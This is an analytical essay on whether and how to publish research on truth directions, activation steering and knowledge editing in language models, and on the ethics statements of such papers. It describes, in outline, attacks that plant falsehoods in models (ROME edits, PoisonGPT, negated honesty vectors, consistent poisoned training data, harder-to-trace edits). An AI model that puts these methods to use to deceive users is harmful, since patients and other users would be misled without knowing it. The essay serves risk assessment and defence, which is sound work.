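A patient who talks to a hospital's chatbot can't inspect its weights, check its signature or steer it. The patient's only defence is to compare important answers with another source. This works against any kind of false answer, but the patient needs a reason to doubt the chatbot.

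Developers who download a model have more options. The most reliable is to check the model's signature, which takes little skill but requires the publisher to have signed it. Without a signature or an original copy, developers can test the model on a list of important facts or delete the largest terms from a suspect matrix, but both methods work best against ROME, and a careful attacker would use a different method.

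Only someone with the original model can see exactly which weights have changed and restore them with certainty. They can also train decoders, masks and honesty directions that others could use on suspect copies. Anyone can download the official release of a popular open-weight model and keep it safe for this purpose, but only the company that runs a closed model can have the original.

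## What have authors said and done when publishing these methods?

Nearly all the attacks and defences described so far depend on methods that researchers chose to publish. Many papers include a short statement on ethics or societal impact, where researchers can describe possible misuse and what they have done about it. The statements discussed below come from well-known papers on truth directions, steering and editing, and from recent editing papers, most of which mention misuse. This selection is incomplete and probably makes such warnings look more common than they are.

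### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejects any paper that omits its checklist, a rule that *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reprints. One checklist question covers societal impact. Authors can answer that it doesn't apply, but they should explain why. Under the guidance, they should consider harm from a technology working as intended, from wrong results during its intended use, and from misuse. Disinformation is one of the examples in the guidance.

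Under the guidance, authors are supposed to point out any direct path to harm, but they don't have to trace remote ones. For example, they can legitimately say that a better image generator could produce deepfakes for disinformation, but they don't need to say that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. Authors who identify a risk could also discuss mitigations, such as gated release (giving a model only to approved users), monitoring for misuse, or publishing a defence alongside an attack. Discussing mitigations is optional, so authors can still answer the question properly if they name a risk and offer none.

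Another question is about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Its examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so researchers could reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover steering vectors or editing code.

Other conferences ask for less detail. ICML requires an impact statement but supplies a stock sentence for papers with nothing particular to highlight. The checklist for the main language-processing conferences includes a question about whether the authors discussed potential risks.

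The distinction between a direct path and a generic method is hard to apply to knowledge editing. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), which studies a family of editing methods, describes itself as a methodological study and identifies no direct societal impacts beyond those of editing research in general. But an editing method seems closer to the image generator than to the optimiser, which can train any network for any purpose. An editing method makes a model state a chosen claim, and misusing it means doing the same with a false claim.

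### Papers on truth directions and steering

Ravfogel and colleagues published the code for their study of how truth directions arise during training, and their paper has no ethics or impact statement. This is hard to object to, because they mostly studied tiny networks trained on four-token sequences, and the work gives an attacker no obvious new ability.

*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention. Its system, LITO, steers a model towards truth at five strengths and uses a trained classifier to judge the five answers. If the classifier rejects all of them, the system replies "I have no comment". In their ethics statement, the researchers wrote that reliable answers could help combat misinformation, but that bad actors could use similar methods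 to "expose or induce false beliefs". They left protections to future research and released their code.

This warning applies more to steering in general than to what LITO added. LITO sets how strongly to steer a model, but Li and colleagues had already explained how to find the directions to steer it in, so keeping LITO private would have done little to hinder an attacker.

Eshuijs and colleagues explicitly justified part of their release. To test whether steering helps an AI judge detect manipulation, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 520 questions. Each had a plain version and a version that told the model to manipulate the user, for example by creating false urgency. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they acknowledged that someone could reuse these instructions to produce manipulation. They still judged the release "net-positive" because the manipulation was subtle and came from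 small open models, and because the release let researchers measure behaviour that would otherwise go untested.

The dataset adds little to what an attacker could do, because anyone can already write a sentence telling an open-weight model to manipulate someone. This is a better reason for thinking the data safe than the subtlety of the manipulation. People and AI judges are most likely to miss subtle manipulation, which is why the researchers needed the dataset.

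The "net-positive" judgement covered only the dataset. The researchers also wrote that a vector that promotes honesty "could be negated to promote dishonesty", and called this a risk of steering methods in general. Keeping their vector private would have made little difference, because their code is public and their method produces such a vector from a single example in about 30 training steps.

Ying and colleagues hoped their study of truth directions would help people monitor models and steer them towards truth. They also worried that better methods might help bad actors make models more subtly misleading, for example by making them more sycophantic. They suggested no safeguard and released the code for all their experiments.

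This danger looks fairly distant, given how little their steering changed a model's answers. In the test closest to it, they steered along a direction specific to sycophancy. This lowered the odds of a correct factual answer more than steering along the general truth direction did, but they didn't measure whether the model flattered users more. The worry is still reasonable, since users may be slow to notice a model that agrees with them too often.

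### Papers on editing facts

When Meng and colleagues published ROME in 2022, they warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. They argued that their work could also make models more transparent and reduce the energy needed to correct errors. They released their code and data. They also advised people not to treat language models as an authority on facts in critical settings, which is sensible but doesn't stop an attacker from editing a model.

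Many later warnings are just as general. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) mentions that people could use editing for the opposite of its purpose or to plant backdoors. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) calls malicious use an "inevitable risk", such as planting harmful knowledge or amplifying bias. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) says its method is only for controlled research and that nobody should deploy it without appropriate safeguards, but its ethics statement doesn't specify any.

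*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes the danger in more detail, warning in its impact statement that someone could plant a false fact without changing a model's surface behaviour, and that a series of edits could build up hidden changes that are hard to detect or reverse. The statement cites Youssef and colleagues, so their warnings have had at least some influence on what editing researchers write. The paper also disclaims any harmful use of the work. Such a disclaimer has no legal force unless the software's licence repeats it, and even then someone could ignore the licence.

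A warning is more useful when it explains what a particular method adds. *DynEdit* (2026) introduces a method for making long series of edits to a model, and acknowledges in its impact statement that this could make models easier to manipulate. The marginal uplift is real because a method that stops long series of edits from ruining a model helps an attacker as well as a developer who wants to update thousands of facts. The researchers hoped that others would work on detecting misuse and restricting edits.

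Two other papers are about editing diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that editing could make a false claim appear across several wordings of a question and when questions approach the fact from either direction. This concern is also specific, because planted facts often don't appear when a user rewords the question.

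*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines whether existing editing methods transfer to these models. Its ethics statement recommends human oversight and tracking a model's origin, but identifies no risks beyond those already in the editing literature. This argument about marginal uplift is incomplete, because if the methods do transfer, people can edit a kind of model they could not edit before. The statement also says that safeguards are particularly important as editing reaches new families of models.

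Gao and colleagues wrote that someone could deliberately insert false information into a deployed model, and that an edited model might cause accidental harm by applying a new fact too widely or giving inconsistent answers. Their mitigations included using controlled benchmarks, removing illogical edits, checking that the model kept its other knowledge, and emphasising plausible facts with supporting context. They recommended verification, monitoring and oversight for any real deployment.

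These steps make the experiments more careful, but they don't restrict someone who runs the public code on a false claim. Supporting context, such as a plausible story, might even help that person by making a planted falsehood more durable. When Gao and colleagues replaced their background stories with bare facts, the edits became much less successful, partly because the models treated the bare facts as fictional.

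Gao and colleagues intended their new dataset, training questions and trained adapters for research use only. They wrote that any release would have to be on terms compatible with those of the original data, models and code. This would respect other people's licences, but it is not a judgement about which files are too dangerous to share.

### Papers that demonstrate attacks or weaknesses

Researchers who demonstrate an attack usually present it as a warning. Chen and colleagues argued that editing gives people a new way to spread misinformation and bias through language models, and published their code. Wang and Shu also published the code for their steering attack and discussed possible countermeasures. In their paper on reconstructing edits, Sun and colleagues also proposed decoys to hide them, in line with the NeurIPS suggestion to publish defences alongside attacks. Mithril Security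 released its altered model, PoisonGPT, and the hosting site later limited access to it.

The harm a demonstration could do also depends on the falsehood it uses. Few people would believe a model that places the Space Needle in Paris, but the claim about microchips in vaccines that Chen and colleagues used could do more damage. That claim made their test more realistic, and it was already circulating widely.

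A study doesn't have to include an attack to be useful to an attacker. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

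share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that just reproduced how often it had seen each solution would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent rule, it scored about 49%, showing no preference for the correct solutions. In a related test, consistent errors made up 80% of the examples, and the model preferred the error in 90% of pairs.

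These results suggest that false pages planted for models to learn from work better when they tell a consistent story. Krestnikov described them as a controlled diagnostic finding, not evidence of a weakness in deployed models, and argued that reporting such failures openly can help people clean training data. That seems fair, because defenders learn that a filter that looks for disagreement between sources would miss coordinated errors, and propagandists hardly need these results to know that they should repeat the same story.

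### Do the warnings change what researchers release?

The next table compares what researchers wrote with what they released. It leaves out the papers written mainly to demonstrate attacks.

| Paper | Risk named | Benefit claimed | Released | Safeguard offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Adding misinformation or bias | More transparent models, cheaper corrections | Code and data | Advice not to rely on models in critical settings |
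| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Inducing false beliefs | More reliable answers | Code | Left to future research |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Reversing the vector, reusing the prompts | Better tests for dishonesty | Code and two datasets | None in their statement |
| Ying and colleagues | Subtly misleading or sycophantic models | Monitoring and more truthful models | Code | None in their statement |
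| Gao and colleagues | Inserting false information | Models that can use updated facts | Code | Checks during the research, advice on deployment |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | No ethics or impact statement | An explanation of truth directions | Code | None |
| Krestnikov | Consistent falsehoods are harder to filter out | Better curation of training data | Problem templates and evaluation logs | None in the statement |

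The first five teams all named a way someone could deliberately misuse their work, and all five released their code. None of them cited the risk of misuse in their statements as a reason to withhold anything, and their concerns had no visible effect on what they released.

This is limited evidence about the effect of such statements. The table would not include a project that a team decided was too dangerous to publish. Researchers may also have dropped a risky experiment or chosen a harmless example without mentioning it. But conferences ask for the statement with the finished paper, which is too late to influence most decisions about the research.

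In a small survey of language researchers, most respondents worried about dual use of their own research but took only limited steps to prevent it. Kaffee and colleagues, who ran the survey, proposed a checklist on dual use that conferences could add to their existing ethics procedures.

In their statements, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, *DynEdit* and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* all call for defences that they do not supply. Some researchers have since built such defences, including Youssef and colleagues, who first detected edits and later reversed them. They began that work in 2024, before most of these statements appeared, so the later statements can't have prompted it.

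## How should researchers decide what to publish?

Most of the teams that named a risk of misuse released their code anyway, and few explained how they had weighed the risk against the benefits. Several frameworks could help researchers weigh them. Some come from debates in 2019 and 2020 about machine-written text and fake video, and others from a 2023 debate on internet forums about interpretability. None deals specifically with truth directions, so each needs some adapting.

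### Who would gain from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The number of people a publication could help to misuse the research depends on what researchers release. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a chatbot spread falsehoods. Ten of them could invent a method, 40 could build one from a description in a paper, 150 could run finished code, and 800 could only download a finished model. Publishing the idea helps the 40. Adding the code also helps the 150, and adding an altered model helps the 800. These numbers are invented, but Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same pattern. An insight matters most to skilled people who nearly reached it themselves, code matters most to less skilled people, and trained weights matter most to people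 who can't afford the training.

For truth directions, publishing the code adds little to publishing the idea, because the simplest method subtracts one average from another. Anyone who understands the idea can ask a coding assistant for the script. The code matters more for knowledge editing, because running ROME's public code takes much less skill than working out its formula, which took a research team.

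Warning about a technology's misuse is redundant when it has a single, obvious one, because defenders already know about it. Reversing an honesty vector is fairly obvious, so another paper that only mentions the possibility would help defenders little. A careful measurement of how well the reversal works would help them more.

Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how easily defenders can adapt knowledge that is useful to attackers, and vice versa. A design for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Research on how models represent truth is much easier for both sides to adapt. An attacker can try reversing an honesty vector, while Sun and colleagues defensively used ROME's formula to work out which subjects someone had edited.

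Researchers often defend a release by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Judging each paper by its marginal uplift conflicts with this approach and can miss cumulative risk, as when twenty papers each make editing slightly easier. But a single team can withhold only its own paper, so marginal uplift is the better guide for it. Conferences and large laboratories can set rules for many papers, so they should consider the combined effect.

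### Degrees of release

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, object to treating publication as a choice between everything and nothing. They wrote about synthetic media, which is audio, video, images or text that a machine has made or altered. They don't recommend one policy, but they set out three choices that researchers can make separately:

- **Content:** Researchers can release a general idea, a detailed paper, code, training data, a trained model or a system that is ready to run.
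- **Timing:** They can release it immediately, after a fixed delay, in stages, or after an event such as someone else replicating the work. They can also review the decision every few months.
- **Distribution:** They can give it to everyone, to people who apply, to people who have passed a security check, or to a group of colleagues they trust.

What researchers should publish depends on the kind of hazard. A product hazard is software that anyone can use for harm, such as a chatbot that already contains a planted falsehood. It mainly helps people with little skill or weak motives. A data hazard is detailed information, such as a trained model or code for editing models. It helps people who have some technical ability but no research team. An attention hazard, such as a well-publicised demonstration, can give attackers an idea they might not have had.

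Reducing one hazard can make another worse. PoisonGPT drew attention to the idea of planting false facts in a shared model, but it also made hosting sites aware that nobody was checking for this. If its makers had not published it, they would have avoided the attention hazard but left the sites with less reason to act.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also ask how close a technique is to regular misuse. Attackers have to learn about it, get it working, and then find it worth continuing. Once a technique is easy to use and has proved profitable, it is hard to take back, which they call the access ratchet. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and its inventors had not shared their code. Editing is further along because public libraries make it fairly easy, but there is no known case of sustained misuse.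 Attackers might also struggle to tell whether a planted fact had changed anyone's mind, which would make it hard to justify continuing.

Careful release can't solve every problem. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a composition problem, in which two pieces of research that seem harmless become dangerous together. One team might publish a way to make model edits last and another a way to make them harder to trace, and neither would see the combined risk in its own paper. They also describe a conflation problem, in which the goal of a field is itself easy to misuse. This describes knowledge editing well, since any improvement in the methods also helps people who want to plant falsehoods.

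### The debate about interpretability

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers understand AI well enough to make it much more powerful, Soares would like them to share their findings only within a network of people at different organisations who promise not to use the findings that way. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings, and acknowledged that closing the field too early would slow its growth.

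Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) have a similar worry in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. They agree with Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, whose earlier post they quote, that no single rule fits every project. They repeat Hobbhahn and Chan's example of two papers on improving AI that named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. (Induction heads are parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text.) They suggest choosing safer topics where possible and sharing risky findings only with selected people, much as only a few secure laboratories keep smallpox samples.

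These writers all worried that interpretability would speed up the development of AI that people can't control. Their main argument doesn't apply to misinformation, which they weren't writing about, because someone who wants a hospital's chatbot to lie about vaccines doesn't need a more capable model. A promise not to build more powerful AI wouldn't protect patients from a planted falsehood, so a trusted network for this research would need different promises and members, including the sites that host models.

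Soares expects that if interpretability becomes good enough to make AI much safer, it will also produce dangerous insights along the way. The same concern applies to research on how models represent truth. Ying and colleagues' steering barely changed a model's factual answers, so it currently offers little to safety researchers or to people seeking to misuse it. A method that could reliably change what a model treats as true would be far more useful to both, and a publication policy suited to today's weak methods may not suit it.

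The smallpox comparison is less helpful. Laboratories can contain a virus if nobody else has a sample, but anyone with an open-weight model and a list of true and false sentences can look for a truth direction. The comparison works better for an altered model, because the laboratory that made it can keep it from leaving.

Some replies are more relevant to misinformation than the posts themselves. One person told Soares that alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend, is almost by definition capabilities research, because the ability to steer a powerful system is a powerful capability. The ability to control what a model asserts is also a powerful capability. Another person accepted that secrecy would make research less efficient, and proposed confidentiality agreements and central lists of trusted people.

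The best reply in favour of openness was that people underestimate the harm of secrecy if they imagine interpretability as one big discovery. In practice, tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The writer of that reply would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could easily look inside their models. The argument also applies to lie detectors, which have needed a lot of outside correction.

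Others doubted that secrecy was practical when so many people openly publish work on making AI more powerful, or feared that the least cautious developers would pull ahead. Mckernon and Shovelain concede that if safety-minded researchers left the field, commercial teams might do the same work less carefully. With misinformation, propagandists might keep developing their methods in private while defenders stopped sharing theirs. Nobody knows whether propagandists are doing this, and they have easier methods available.

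### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared misuses such as fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media, which it listed in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released four sizes of the model over nine months (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI staggered the release to give people time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and adapt to it.

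Critics thought delaying GPT-2's release was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team published a similar model in full, he argued that the models did carry dangers, but that people needed access to them to guard against misuse.

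OpenAI published the two largest versions partly because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse" during the staged release. This result is hard to interpret because the model may have been less useful to propagandists than OpenAI feared, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The students' replica makes it less likely that the delay prevented misuse. After its full release, GPT-2 XL became a common test model for researchers who edit facts and for those who detect the edits, a benefit that would have been hard to predict in 2019.

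Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secret. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A truth direction is harder to release in stages than a model that comes in several sizes, because if researchers published results for a small model first, others could immediately apply the same method to a larger one.

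A team at the University of Washington took a more open approach with Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reports that people rated Grover's disinformation as more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans. The team argued that defenders needed to study such a model before fake news written by models became common. It published the dataset and the code for building Grover, gave the larger trained versions to researchers who asked by email, and made those versions public several months later.

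The case for releasing Grover rested partly on the finding that the best models for generating fake news were also the best at detecting it. But Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the team used the detector to filter out the Grover articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. They see this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available, because attackers could use it in the same way. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) reports that Grover was the best defence against its own propaganda, but neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake reviews.

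An attacker can weaken defences against edited facts by switching the editing method from ROME to AlphaEdit, which makes the edit harder to trace. If a team justifies publishing an attack by saying it will lead to defences, the team should therefore test those defences on attacks they were not designed for.

### The decision to withhold cryptographic methods

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027.

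According to the statement, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

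Five days earlier, Anthropic had handled a different result more openly, publishing an attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the newer standards. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer, and against the current standards it takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Anthropic said the attack posed no real-world risk, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). The two decisions suggest that Anthropic judged each finding by its danger to systems in use.

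The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

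Withholding the methods makes sense here because people can replace the weak cryptography. The newer standards rely on different mathematics, so systems that switch to them are safe from these weaknesses. Software flaws are often easier to fix.

A truth direction seems to arise as models learn from text, rather than from a flaw in one product, so there may be no equally capable model without one. Removing it would also take away the signal that defenders want to monitor. Secrecy would have no natural end date, because switching to another model would never make publication safe.

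A closer precedent is a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, the only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have been expensive and slow. Even in that case, owners could eventually change their locks.

Some problems in this field resemble software flaws that can be fixed. If researchers discover that a hosting site's scanner misses a certain kind of altered model, they should tell the site privately so it can improve the scanner, then publish after a fixed period, as security researchers do.

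### Openness and restraint

Publishing lets other people find mistakes. Cooney and colleagues were able to find an apparent error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' lie detector because its code was public. A company relying on the original figure would have expected to miss at most 4% of lies but would have missed about 27%.

Secrecy would also give a few companies more control. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restricting research can concentrate power and make advances seem more threatening than they are. If only large developers had good truth probes, outsiders could not independently check a developer's claim that its model was honest.

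People who favour openness often add that others will soon rediscover a simple method. Suppose a team withholds a method and someone else publishes it T months later. If attackers would have used it to cause harm worth A each month, and defenders would have used it to prevent harm worth D, then:

harm avoided by withholding = T × (A − D)

With A = 5 and D = 2, withholding avoids 6 units of harm if rediscovery takes two months, and 36 if it takes a year. If D is larger than A, the result is negative, which means withholding does harm. Quick rediscovery makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make a harmful release beneficial. The formula leaves out the wider benefits of open science and assumes that defenders don't use the delay to prepare. If they do, as the companies switching their cryptography intend to, a short delay can have a lasting benefit.

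One reason for restraint is that publication is hard to reverse. A team that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't collect every copy once the model is out. Hugging Face could disable PoisonGPT, but not the copies that people had already downloaded. If this argument were decisive, it would block all research, so it should count most when the possible harm is serious and little would be lost by waiting.

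Ready-made tools strengthen that case because they help people who could not have built an attack themselves, and because defenders may be slow to respond. Even if the steering libraries that lack integrity checks added them immediately, users would still have to install the new versions.

### Three decisions worked through

Suppose a research team finds a truth direction in a popular open-weight model and writes code that computes it. To test defences, the team also builds a steering vector that makes the model less truthful and an edited copy of the model that gives dangerous advice about vaccines. The team could publish any of the finding, the code, and these two ready-to-use tools.

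| | The finding | The code | The ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers would gain | An idea that is already public | A little time | A working attack that takes little skill |
| What defenders would gain | A possible signal to monitor | A way to check and reuse the method | Samples for testing detectors |
| What could undo the harm | No patch, but little harm to undo | No patch, but little harm to undo | Deleting copies and reinstalling the original model |

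The team should publish its finding of a truth direction in full. Researchers have described truth directions for years, and knowing that one exists isn't enough for an attacker to make a model state a chosen falsehood. The finding is at most a weak attention hazard, and keeping it secret would prevent other researchers from testing whether the direction tracks truth.

The answer would change if the finding included a reliable way to change the model's answers, especially one that needed only text, because an attacker could use it on closed chatbots with far more users. Akar has already reproduced some effects of steering with text, although not for truthfulness. If the team could use text to produce false answers, it should tell the affected developers first and agree on a publication date that gives them time to test possible protections. If the developers found no protection by then, the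 team could still publish the general result and withhold the working text.

The team should also publish the code, because the method is simple and others need the code to look for errors. It could follow Shevlane and Dafoe's suggestion to put extra effort into defensive tools, such as a monitor with tested false-alarm rates. Leaving out an option to reverse the direction would offer little protection, since a user could add a minus sign.

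The answer could be different for code that does more than find the direction. For example, a program that automatically searches for settings that make a model's answers false but still fluent would do the hardest part of an attacker's work. The team should then publish enough detail for reviewers to assess the results, but share the code only with researchers who apply for access. If equally effective code were already public, restricting this code would achieve very little, and the team might as well release it.

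The team should not post the edited model publicly. Most readers could judge the research without it, from the method and test results, and someone with no technical skill could put the file straight into a chatbot. People who build detectors need realistic samples, so the team could share the model with them and with hosting sites. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access to new models, which would also stop developers from cutting off auditors who report bad results. A similar board could handle requests for the edited model.

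The team could also publish the file's hash, which would let sites recognise exact copies, although changing a single weight would defeat this check.

The steering vector is less dangerous if it only makes answers less reliable and doesn't let users choose a particular falsehood. Anyone with the published code could probably make a similar one, so withholding it would do less good. The team still doesn't need to include it in the public release, and should treat it like the edited model if it makes false answers common and convincing.

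Releasing the edited model publicly could be acceptable if the edit only made it state that the Space Needle is in Paris. Few people would believe this, and the model would still be useful for testing detectors. The risk would also be lower if hosting sites reliably blocked such files and most users checked signatures, but neither is true today.

If the vaccine claims were convincing and known detectors missed them, even sharing the model with approved researchers could be too risky, because a single leak would make it public. The team could instead run detectors that outsiders submit, without giving anyone the model file.

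A research team could also decide not to build a model that would be dangerous to release. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the choice of research projects may matter as much as how researchers release the results. A team that plants only harmless falsehoods in its model never has a dangerous model to protect, but it will learn less from its tests about claims that people might believe.
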